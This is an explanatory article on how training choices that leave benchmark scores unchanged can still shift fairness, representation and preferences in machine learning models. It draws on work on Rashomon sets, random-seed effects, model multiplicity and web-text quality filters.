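# How training choices that leave performance unchanged can encode values in machine learning models

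## What does it mean for a training choice to be neutral in performance but not in values?

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. Developers supply examples, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs fit those examples, and the developers then score the result on cases they held back. Developers make a long series of decisions along the way, many of which barely change the score. A bank that trains a model on past loans can replace a missing income with the average income or drop the incomplete application. A laboratory that trains a chatbot can keep very short web pages or throw them out. A decision is a performance-neutral choice when its options score the same, within a tolerance the developer has fixed.

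Models with equal scores can still behave differently. If poorer applicants leave the income field blank more often, the bank's two options may produce models with the same overall accuracy but different error rates for the poor. Value encoding is a systematic effect of this kind, in which a design choice changes whom a model represents, whom it misjudges or what it prefers. An effect is systematic if it recurs when the developers train the model again. The term includes effects that nobody wanted or even noticed, and it does not imply bad faith.

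### One pipeline, stage by stage

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The training decisions behind the Olmo 3 language models are easy to see because the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they built the models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

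The team began by collecting text from 104 snapshots of the web made by Common Crawl, a public web archive, with a cutoff of 31 December 2024. That source is missing anything people wrote after that date or on pages the crawler did not visit.

Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repetition. A language classifier then kept only documents containing English text. Together these filters cut the pool by 84.6%, from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

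The team removed duplicate web pages, which brought the pool down to 9.7 billion documents. From each cluster of near-identical pages, they kept the one with the latest crawl date. To decide how much of each topic to include, they trained many tiny models on different blends of text, used the results to predict how any other blend would score, and chose the blend with the best predicted average. That blend had a far larger share of science and software text than the web does.

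After the main run, the team trained the 32-billion-parameter model for a shorter phase on selected material. They ran this phase twice in parallel and merged the two resulting models into one.

In preference tuning, developers show the model pairs of answers and train it to favour one of each pair. For many pairs, the team took the favoured answer from Qwen3 32B, a large model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected answer from a much smaller Qwen3 model, so an answer counted as better because the larger model wrote it.

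The team ran the later training stages several times with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and other settings, so they had to choose which model to keep and which tests to use. They dropped BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, from their base-model suite because models tended to swing between the two answers.

A finished model produces a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling rule draws one. Temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw, and top-p limits the draw to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. For its main chat evaluations, the team used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, as several earlier projects had done.

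A model that scores loan applications goes through a shorter version of the same sequence, usually without the preference and sampling stages.

### Metrics, ties and noise

A performance metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs on a set of test cases into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. The standard definition of machine learning includes such a metric. In this definition, which *Learning by Design* (Enni and Assent, 2021) quotes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, a program learns from experience E at tasks T if its performance, as measured by P, improves with E. Because the definition measures success only by P, two models that score the same on P are equally successful under it, and a developer who has accepted P as the goal has no further reason to prefer either.

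Such ties are normal. Enni and Assent point out that many possible models fit any given dataset, so something besides the data has to determine which one training produces. The type of model and the exact quantity it optimises do this, and developers can be wrong about which solutions these choices favour. Enni and Assent give the example of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Developers had assumed that these networks recognised objects by building up complex shapes, but later experiments showed that they relied on surface texture. Researchers use the term underspecification for the general condition in which training data and test scores do not determine how a model behaves in new settings.

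When two options perform equally well, developers choose between them on practical grounds such as speed and memory use. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, says a change should be accepted only if it improves the capabilities the developer is after, or brings another benefit, such as faster output, lower memory use or better stability, without hurting performance "beyond your acceptable limits". Hugging Face followed this reasoning for its own 3-billion-parameter model. *SmolLM3* describes a comparison of two designs for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. The designs performed equally well, and the developers chose the one that needs much less memory when the model generates text. Saving memory is a good reason to choose a design, but the comparison would not have included differences in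 which people each design misjudges unless someone had decided to measure them.

Noise is another reason to ignore small gaps. Ettinger and colleagues ran each of their evaluations three times on 14 models. The average standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad exam. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between two single scores is √2 times as large, or about 2.1 points on GPQA and 0.3 on MMLU. A one-point gap could therefore easily be noise on GPQA but probably isn't on MMLU, so the tolerance should depend on the benchmark. These figures cover only the noise from testing the same model repeatedly. Retraining it with another random seed, which determines such things as initial weights and data order, would add more.

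### The two-part definition

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, turn the idea of "same score, different behaviour" into a definition with two conditions. Take two models, h₁ and h₂. For each performance metric i that the developer checks, let δᵢ(h₁, h₂) be the difference between the models on that metric, and let εᵢ be the tolerance. The models belong to the same Rashomon set if

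δᵢ(h₁, h₂) ≤ εᵢ for every performance metric i.

They exhibit multiplicity if, in addition, they differ by more than a threshold on some further measure M:

δᴹ(h₁, h₂) > εᴹ.

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give plausible but incompatible accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman applied it to statistical modelling in 2001.

Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 applicants, 500 from cities and 500 from the countryside. Model 1 misjudges 50 people in each group. Model 2 misjudges 20 city applicants and 80 rural ones. Both are 90% accurate, so the difference in performance is zero. Let M be the gap between the rural and urban error rates. The gap is 0 points for Model 1 and 12 points for Model 2 (16% against 4%), so the pair exhibits multiplicity at a threshold of 5 points. If the bank also counts this gap as a performance metric,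 with a tolerance of 5 points, the two models are no longer in each other's Rashomon set and the choice between them is no longer neutral. Neutrality always depends on the metrics and tolerances that someone chose.

M can be almost anything that matters when a model is used. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 80 papers and found that 35% dealt with conflicting predictions, while only about 24% covered forms of multiplicity other than predictions and explanations, such as differences in fairness or in how well a model handles unfamiliar data. Much of the earlier formal work also held the dataset and the family of models fixed. The broader definition includes decisions about collecting and cleaning data, which matters here because most of the Olmo 3 decisions above came before any training.

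Averages can hide such a difference even when a developer checks the right metric. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) applies the definition of a Rashomon set to cases where several parties, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their records. Two models can match on accuracy averaged over all the hospitals and still differ widely at one of them. The paper therefore defines separate Rashomon sets for the whole federation and for each participant, plus one that requires a given share of participants to agree.

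The definition compares models in pairs, so small differences can accumulate across a series of models. If B scores within one point of A, and C within one point of B, C may still be two points from A. A set of equally good models therefore needs a fixed reference, and Heilmann and colleagues measure candidates against a baseline model. Hugging Face, by contrast, advises developers to fold each successful change into a new baseline and test the next change against that. This is efficient, but ten changes that each lower the score by 0.3 points, all within a tolerance of half a point, lower it by three points in total. A measure that nobody tracks, such as the gap between rural and urban errors, can drift in the same way unnoticed.

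### Intention, convention and chance

Whether a training choice is neutral in performance but not in values doesn't depend on what the developer knew or intended. Ganesh and colleagues treat this as a separate question, and classify design choices by the developer's degree of knowledge and intent.

A developer makes an intentional choice with an understanding of its effect, for example by adding a penalty during training to reduce bias. A conventional choice follows habit, convenience or a lack of alternatives, without knowledge of its effect. The usual case is copying popular settings from another project. The random seed is the standard example of an arbitrary choice. Nobody can predict how a given seed will affect the finished model, so developers have to train several models and compare them to find out.

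Knowledge alone does not make a choice intentional. Ganesh and colleagues consider a developer who starts from a particular pretrained model because no other is available. They do not call this choice intentional, even if the developer knows exactly what the new model will inherit from the pretrained one.

Whether a setting is chosen by convention or by chance matters once several organisations build models for the same purpose. If every bank copies the same settings, an applicant whom one bank's model wrongly rejects is more likely to be rejected by the next, which Ganesh and colleagues call homogenization. Errors that depend on a random seed tend to affect different people at different banks, but that does not help an applicant who has only one bank to go to.

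Ganesh and colleagues say that every choice involves some mix of the three. For example, the Olmo 3 team used four datasets as examples of good text to train the classifier that rates the quality of web pages. The team followed convention in taking two of them from an earlier project, and intentionally added two collections of chatbot conversations.

A later filter in the same pipeline involves values more directly. The team took many of its worked examples of step-by-step reasoning from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, then removed those that contained an excessive number of Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". The removal was plainly deliberate, but the cutoff for an excessive number of characters was almost certainly at least partly arbitrary.

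That filter also shows how much a claim about value encoding needs behind it. The filter changed the training data; that much follows from what it does. Whether it changed the finished model is a different claim, and testing it takes a second model trained on the unfiltered examples. Whether performance stayed the same is a third, and takes scores for both models. The team did check its filtering, on an internal benchmark that it wrote by hand and used, in its own words, to "vibe test the model". A check like that can catch odd behaviour, but it cannot separate the effect of one filter from the effect of the others. The 84.6% cut in the web pool is likewise a fact about data and, taken alone, leaves open what the model would have been like without it. (Whether a choice of this kind deserves the philosophers' term "value-laden" depends on which of several senses one has in mind.)

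### Tested, untested, or tested somewhere else

Some choices look neutral because developers tested them and found no difference, as with the attention design in SmolLM3. Such a result covers only what the tests measured, and is only as precise as they were. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) altered a single neuron in each of several language models to set their bias in investment decisions to chosen levels. The models' investment preferences changed, but no benchmark score moved by more than 1.60 points, and no loss remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The confidence bounds still allowed for a loss of almost 2.5 points in the least certain model, so the result does not establish that performance was unchanged. Because the experiment deliberately edited finished models, it shows that preferences can change with little change in benchmark scores, but not how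 often ordinary training decisions have this effect.

Many more choices look neutral because nobody has measured them. Hugging Face acknowledges that developers lack the time and computing power to test everything, so they start from a proven design and inherit its settings. Qwen's developers based their first models on the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2's developers started from that of DeepSeek-V3. Ettinger and colleagues worked out their mix of web topics on an older dataset while they were still preparing their own, expecting the preferences to carry over. They may well be right, but the effects of an untested choice on scores, or on anything else, are unknown, so calling it neutral is a guess.

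A choice may also be neutral only at the scale or on the metric that developers tested. Hugging Face compared its two attention designs on models trained on 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 11 trillion it used to train SmolLM3. The company warns that promising small-scale results sometimes fail to hold at full size. In the Olmo 3 project, the chosen blend of web topics improved the average score across 54 tasks but slightly worsened performance on 13 of them.

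In the clearest case, from a later stage of that project, Ettinger and colleagues extended one phase of training for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300. Scores went from 96.1 to 96.2 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and from 91.4 to 91.5 and 83.5 to 83.3 on two programming benchmarks. All three changes are smaller than the noise the team had measured, so a developer who checked only these benchmarks would have judged the extra training neutral. But the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The team's other tests also showed a gain of 20 points in following precise instructions and a loss of 5 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality.

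## How far apart can equally accurate models be?

If two models give different yes-or-no answers about the same person, one of them must be wrong. The number of disagreements therefore can't exceed the two models' combined number of errors, which limits how far apart accurate models can be.

### A limit on disagreement

Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of the two models, and let b be the share of cases that both get wrong. The first model errs alone on e₁ − b of the cases and the second on e₂ − b, so

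disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

Disagreement is largest when the models never make the same mistake (b = 0), which gives the upper limit of e₁ + e₂. It is smallest when the worse model makes every mistake the better one makes, which gives the lower limit of |e₁ − e₂|.

Two loan models that are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 applicants can treat as many as 200 of them differently. Each model misjudges 100 people, and the models differ on 200 if nobody is misjudged by both. If they misjudge the same 100 people, they treat every applicant the same way. If their errors are independent, about 10 people will be misjudged by both, and the models will treat about 180 differently.

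The limit also doesn't determine which people are misjudged. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 applicants moved to the country recently. One model has the same error rate for newcomers and everyone else, so it misjudges 12 of the newcomers and 88 of the other 880 applicants. The other model gets all 880 right and misjudges 100 of the newcomers, an error rate of 83%. Both models are 90% accurate, but they disagree about at least 176 people. Even two models with identical group error rates, each misjudging 12 newcomers and 88 others, can misjudge entirely different individuals.

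With more models to choose from, the choice matters for more people. Suppose ten models each make 100 errors on the same 1,000 applicants, and no two models are wrong about the same person. Any two models still disagree about only 200 people, but every applicant gets a wrong answer from exactly one of the ten. A study of these models could report 20% disagreement if it compared them in pairs, or 100% if it counted everyone about whom at least two models disagree.

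### Underspecification and stress tests

The arithmetic allows large differences but doesn't show how often they occur. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for them in working systems. They attribute such differences to underspecification, meaning that many models can score equally well on held-out data, and the scores alone don't determine which one a training procedure returns.

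When a training procedure is underspecified, two models from it can have different faults, whereas in a more familiar problem they share the same one. D'Amour and colleagues describe an earlier study of skin cancer in which an image classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in those data, so the most accurate model had to use it, and a second model from the same procedure would have had the same fault.

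The team looked for such differences with stress tests, which measure behaviour that an ordinary test set doesn't cover. A stratified test compares scores across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as blurred photographs. A contrastive test alters one feature of an input, such as the gender of a pronoun, and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

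*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarises results for fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. The copies scored almost identically on ImageNet, but their scores varied by orders of magnitude more on some tests with blurred or pixelated pictures. A copy that did well on one kind of damage did not necessarily do well on another.

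The main medical example was a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The team tested it on images from several types of camera, including a fifth type absent from the training images. Scores on that camera varied more from seed to seed than one would expect from the ordinary test results. In a second system, for skin conditions, accuracy within skin-type groups varied with the seed while overall accuracy stayed stable. In the language tests, the seed affected how much models built on BERT, an early Google language model, relied on associations between gender and occupation.

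D'Amour and Heller plot the image results as multiples of the spread on the ordinary test. That spread was very small, so even a large multiple of it could still be small, and we can't tell from these ratios alone how many patients would get a different result.

### Changing only the random seed

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) identified which part of the seed affects fairness. They trained a small neural network to predict from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000. Their fairness measure, average odds, is the mean of two gaps between the network's results for men and women. Suppose the network correctly labels 70% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women, and wrongly labels 12% of the other men and 8% of the other women as high earners. The gaps are 10 and 4 points, so the average odds score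 is 7. A score of 0 would mean equal treatment.

To separate the effects of initial weights and data order, the team trained 50 networks with different initial weights and the same data order, then 50 with the same initial weights and different data orders. They tracked fairness over many epochs, or complete passes through the data. The fairness scores of networks trained with the same data order rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for networks trained with different orders. Data order therefore caused nearly all of the variation in fairness. The team found the same pattern when it trained networks to predict employment (0.89 against 0.01) and to recognise smiles in photographs (0.92 against 0.01). Overall performance varied much less than fairness did.

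The examples that a network sees last have the most influence on its fairness. When Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved networks from different runs and trained each on the same final batches, their fairness scores converged, regardless of their earlier training. The team could also control the scores by reordering the data. One epoch that ended with equal numbers of high- and low-earning women made the network about as fair as established methods for reducing bias do, while one that ended with three low-earning women for every high-earning one made it less fair. Neither reordering added or removed data, and overall performance barely changed. A developer or attacker who controls the order of the data can therefore choose an outcome that the random seed usually determines.

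Chance also affected some groups more than others. High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and their predictions were almost twice as likely to change during later training as those of any other group. Their greater exposure to chance counts as value encoding because it recurs from run to run, unlike the result of a single seed, which may help or harm them by luck.

Larger language models have the same problem. Ganesh and colleagues cite another team that trained BERT from scratch 25 times, changing only the seed. Fairness varied so much that the team questioned the value of common methods for reducing bias. (A later section covers how seeds affect reward models.) Few developers can afford 25 training runs, but one may be enough to estimate this variation. In the census experiment, fairness scores from successive epochs of one run had nearly the same distribution as scores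 from 200 separate runs.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied a different source of chance, the selection of training examples. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models trained by the same procedure on different samples of equal size give a person the same answer. If 90% of a large set of models would approve an applicant, self-consistency for that applicant is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If the models split evenly, it is 50%, and the decision is no better than a coin toss. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, reports that for some people the variation is large enough to make decisions effectively arbitrary. The earlier paper concludes that "it is arguably unreasonable to assign these metrics much value in practice", referring to standard fairness and accuracy scores. That goes further than Ganesh and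 colleagues, who treat the variation as something developers can measure and partly control.

### Medical images and recidivism

Two newer studies appear to disagree about how much this matters for individuals. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four network designs. The 50 models in each combination differed only in the random initial weights of their last layer. The share of test images on which any of the 50 disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. They conclude that relying on a single model makes some patients' diagnoses depend on a random seed.

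Singh and Castillo (2026), however, conclude in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that having many similarly accurate models need not lead to severe disagreement. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. From records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 alternative models with similar error rates. Two of these models gave the same prediction for an average of 91% of the people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of them.

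The results look less contradictory on a common scale. The table compares the two extremes of the medical study with the recidivism study.

| | Blood cells (ConvNeXt) | Breast ultrasound (EfficientNetB2) | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 50 | 50 | 78 |
| Average error rate | 0.8% | 11.5% | about 35% |
| Average disagreement between two models | 0.4% | 10.6% | 9% |
| Cases with any disagreement | 1.2% | 50% | about 30% |

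The 35% is the error rate of the models from which Singh and Castillo began their search. Two recidivism models disagree about as often as two ultrasound models, and far more often than two blood-cell models. Among the 1,881 people released in 2019, a disagreement rate of 9% means that switching models would change the prediction for about 170. Whether that is severe is a matter of judgement, but it is hardly negligible for a tool that informs parole decisions.

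The studies differ in how close disagreement came to its maximum. Singh and Castillo extend the limit on disagreement to any number of models. If r out of K models misclassify a person, r(K − r) pairs disagree about that person, and the total is greatest when errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. For a large set of models with average error rate e, the maximum average disagreement is close to 2e(1 − e), or about 46% at an error rate of 35%. The recidivism models, with that error rate, disagreed on average about 9% of people. By the formula for two models, a typical pair must then misclassify the same 31% or so of people, so nearly nine in ten of one model's errors are also errors of the other. When two of these models agree about a person, both are wrong roughly a third of the time. For ultrasound, the proportion of shared errors is only a little over half.

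Several things could explain the greater overlap. Singh and Castillo suggest that their constraints helped. They required that worse circumstances never lower a person's risk score, and they kept only models with small gaps in error rates between groups. Both rules exclude models that were accurate enough to qualify. The models' form probably matters too. Each recidivism model is a scoring sheet that adds up weighted answers to at most 43 questions, whereas the medical networks have millions of parameters. The weights still varied considerably between sheets, but the sheets mostly disagreed about people close to the cutoff. The amount of data may also matter, since the recidivism models learned from about 10,000 releases and the ultrasound models from 546 images. Reoffending also depends on events after release that no prison record contains, so every model is likely to miss many of the same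 people. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

The results differ partly because the studies define "equally accurate" differently. Singh and Castillo accepted models within one percentage point of the best error rate they found on the training data. Lockfisch and colleagues used a statistical test to check whether two models could be told apart, and with only 156 ultrasound images in the test set, they often couldn't be. In one ultrasound set, accuracy varied by as much as 16 points. Two models that far apart must disagree on at least 16% of images, regardless of how the seed affects results for individual patients. A stricter test, which looks only at the images on which two models differ, distinguished many more models. For one design on abdominal scans, just 12% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best on the test data.

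The medical results also seem to conflict with Ganesh and colleagues' finding that initial weights hardly matter, because Lockfisch and colleagues changed only those weights. The results can both be true if changing the initial weights alters predictions for individual patients but leaves group averages the same. Training length may also contribute, because the census networks trained for 300 epochs and the medical models for at most 15, so the effect of the initial weights had longer to fade in the census networks.

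Raising accuracy reduces disagreement between models. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million, accuracy on retinal scans rose by 4.4 points and the share of scans on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and overall agreement hardly changed, but 5.2% of the X-rays went from unanimous to disputed or the reverse. The larger network therefore changed which patients' diagnoses depended on the choice of model.

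The search for models in the recidivism study ran out of time before it could prove that it had found the best ones. An equally good model outside the 78 might give different predictions for some of the people on whom all 78 agreed, so the 30% is a minimum. For disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score that any of the models gives.

### Whether the difference reaches a decision

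Tools like RisCanvi advise human decision-makers, who may ignore or correct an arbitrary score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), during the 2022 admissions round at a selective US university. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission, one from the previous year's applications and the other from the previous two years'. The second was slightly better, ranking a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 87.8% of the time, against 86.9% for the first. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers showed admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 from one of the two models, chosen at random. The officers didn't know which model it came from.

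The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, although their average scores were the same to three decimal places. That percentage isn't comparable with the 9% in the recidivism study, because a ten-point scale allows many more small differences. In about 45% of the disagreements, the scores differed by a single point.

Showing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to decisions, and that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of the applicants with conflicting scores were admitted, so a one-point effect would equal a quarter of a typical applicant's chance. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect that is small across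 all admissions but matters to individual applicants.

Admission rates followed no consistent pattern when the gap between the scores was larger. When the first model's score was three points higher, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants whose higher score was shown and 1.6% of those whose lower score was shown. (The paper's table lists this difference as negative, but the admission rates imply that it is positive.) When the second model's score was five points higher, however, the university admitted none of the applicants whose higher score was shown and 4.7% of the others. These groups are small, and with a dozen such comparisons, a few misleading results are likely.

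The experiment doesn't show whether officers paid little attention to the scores or used them while allowing for error. Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often. The models were trained to predict admission, so this would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores, though Lee and colleagues take it as a sign that the scores mattered.

The setting also made a small effect more likely. The officers were experienced, read essays and recommendation letters alongside the score, and used it only as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. Where software automatically rejects applicants below a fixed cutoff, no officer can discount the score, so an applicant whom two models place on opposite sides of the cutoff gets a different decision depending on which model is used.

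## What do text quality filters keep and discard?

A quality filter is a rule or classifier used to select documents for a language model's training set. It works the same way in every run, whereas a new random seed may undo the accidental effects of the last one. If the filter tends to reject one group's writing, it will remove that group's text from the training data disproportionately in every run.

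Much of the web consists of copied privacy policies, stray code, spam and pornography, and few people would want a model to learn from all of it, so developers filter it. Each filter uses a simpler measure in place of quality, such as how much a page resembles Wikipedia or how often it contains the word "the", and discards pages that fail, even good ones.

### How a quality classifier works

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer chooses a reference corpus of texts to serve as examples of good writing, often Wikipedia, books or news articles, and trains a classifier to tell these texts from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues turned each document into a list of 384 numbers that roughly represents its content, then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no questions, to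 equal samples from the two collections. The classifier gives each web page a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is to have come from the reference corpus. The developer then keeps only the pages that score above a chosen threshold, such as the top 10%.

The classifier is trained on text labeled by source, without a definition of good writing. Text from the web is labeled "low quality", so the label covers excellent web pages as well as spam.

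A perfect classifier would give a document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of drawing such a document from the reference corpus and from the web. Suppose film reviews make up 10% of both collections, while physics explanations make up 4% of the reference corpus and 0.5% of the web. If the classifier can recognise only the type of document, film reviews score 0.5 and physics explanations 0.89. The physics pages rank higher even though the reference corpus contains more than twice as many film reviews. A high score therefore requires a document to be unlike the rest of the web as well as like the reference corpus, and the lowest scores go to kinds of writing that are common online but rare in the reference corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters work mainly by removing noise, and that the pages they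 keep need not resemble the reference corpus closely.

The choice of threshold is separate from the choice of classifier. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly licensed text, reports using an existing classifier with an "extremely low threshold" only to remove noisy pages. A strict threshold on the same scores would discard most of the web.

That classifier came from the DataComp-LM project, whose reference corpus combined ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, with OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and mostly model-written answers. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier of the same design and found that it gave some meaningless strings of symbols a 100% probability of being high quality. The strings superficially resembled formulas or code, and the classifier was too small to detect whether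 they made sense.

### Rules, word lists and another model's ratings

Other filters use fixed rules. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) applied several of them to one pool of web text. A rule against excessive repetition kept 45.3% of the text. Another rule, which requires at least two occurrences of words such as "the", "of" and "with", kept 50.4%. A well-written page in Polish would fail this second rule, even though it has no explicit language requirement.

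Language identification filters use a classifier to estimate the probability that a page is in English, and the developer picks a cutoff for keeping the page. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists a cutoff of 0.5 for Meta's LLaMA models and 0.99 for C4, a web dataset that Google built.

A word blocklist removes any text that contains a listed word, regardless of context. The blocklist used to build C4 consists mostly of sexual words, so it can remove sex education and medical advice along with pornography.

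The filter for FineWeb-Edu, a dataset from Hugging Face, is based on a prompt instead of a reference corpus. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) explains that a large language model, Llama 3 70B, first rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value according to written criteria. Running a model that large on the whole web would cost too much, so the developers trained a model of 110 million parameters to imitate its ratings. The filter usually keeps pages that score 3 or higher. The developers at least wrote down what they wanted, but the results depend on how the large model applied the criteria and how well the small one copied its ratings.

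### School newspapers

Much later work builds on *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* by Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022). The team rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Their reference corpus contained 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books and OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times. They took another 240 million words from ordinary web pages. The classifier distinguished the reference text from the ordinary web pages with 91.7% accuracy.

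They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Student newspapers cover similar subjects across the country, and each has an address that researchers can match with census data. Neither this study nor the later studies of occupation, dialect and style involved training a language model on the text that passed the filters, so the findings concern training data rather than trained models.

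Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. In a regression on 968 schools, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant, any of the following went with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score:

- an increase of 14 points in the urban share of the county's population
- an increase of 17 points in the share of adults with a degree
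- a doubling of home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students.

Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which doesn't fit a simple story about money.

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The regression estimates that a school in a fully urban county would have an average score about 12 points higher than one in a fully rural county if the urban area also had a share of graduates 40 percentage points higher, homes worth four times as much and a school four times the size. But all the measured factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's surroundings predict its score poorly.

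Topic made a bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The regression on schools did not include topic, so some of the urban advantage may come from urban students writing more about national politics, and some from style. The same newspapers lose text whatever the cause, but a developer would need to know the cause to correct the imbalance.

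The scores did not match other standards of quality either. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value means the shares of reliable and unreliable articles passing the filter would differ by at most about two percentage points at any cutoff. Among 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, the filter's score barely correlated with the examiners' grade (r = 0.12). The essay question mattered far more, with answers about advertising scoring almost 70 points higher than answers about whether to travel in a group. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning fiction and nonfiction, and lower even than amateur fan fiction.

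OpenAI called its reference texts "high-quality" without defining the term. These tests rule out truth and literary merit, two meanings a reader might have assumed, though a filter can be useful without detecting either.

The finding about wealth and education is now widely cited. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) restates it as a general tendency of quality filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, but the direct evidence comes from only one rebuilt filter and one kind of amateur journalism.

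### Occupations and regions

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on a much broader sample of 10.3 million websites, each with a page where its creators describe themselves. From these pages, they extracted what the sites were about, what individual creators did and where they were. They then applied the filters to a different, random page from each site.

To compare filters with different scales, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under each. A filter whose scores were unrelated to occupation would remove about the same share of pages from every occupation. The table lists the roles that lost the largest and smallest shares. Two of the language classifiers gave so many pages the same score that the cut removed less than a tenth. The Gopher rules, which Google DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, have fixed cutoffs that remove far more than a tenth.

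| Filter | Pages removed | Role that lost most | Role that did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (GPT-3) | 10% | home inspector (33%) | correspondent |
| Reddit links (The Pile) | 10% | home inspector (31%) | game developer |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia (LLaMA) | 10% | quilter (25%) | correspondent |
| Wikipedia alone | 10% | wedding planner (21%) | laureate |
| Predictability to a model of Wikipedia text | 10% | jewellery designer (17%) | law clerk |
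| fastText (English) | 10% | lighting designer (19%) | Christian |
| CLD3 (English) | 10% | lighting designer (24%) | counsellor |
| langdetect (English) | 8.7% | production designer (11%) | witch |
| CLD2 (English) | 5.2% | laureate (13%) | content strategist |
| Gopher rules | 26% of individuals' pages | jewellery designer (42%) | counsellor |

For the first seven filters, the last column names the role with the largest share of pages in the top-scoring tenth. For the other three, it names the role that lost the smallest share.

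The quality classifiers largely sorted pages by subject. Reddit users share a lot of news and technology, and the classifiers that used their links as examples of good text gave high scores to pages by correspondents and game developers. Wikipedia covers music and science extensively, and a classifier trained on Wikipedia alone gave high scores to pages by sopranos, conductors and laureates. CLD2 removed pages by sopranos, conductors and laureates at about twice its average rate, perhaps because foreign names and titles made the pages look less English. Pages by home inspectors did badly under several filters because those filters disfavored pages about houses.

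Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' under all the filters, partly because many businesses' pages are short lists of products. Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because organisations have professional editors. People in more prestigious occupations had higher quality scores, but the relationship was small.

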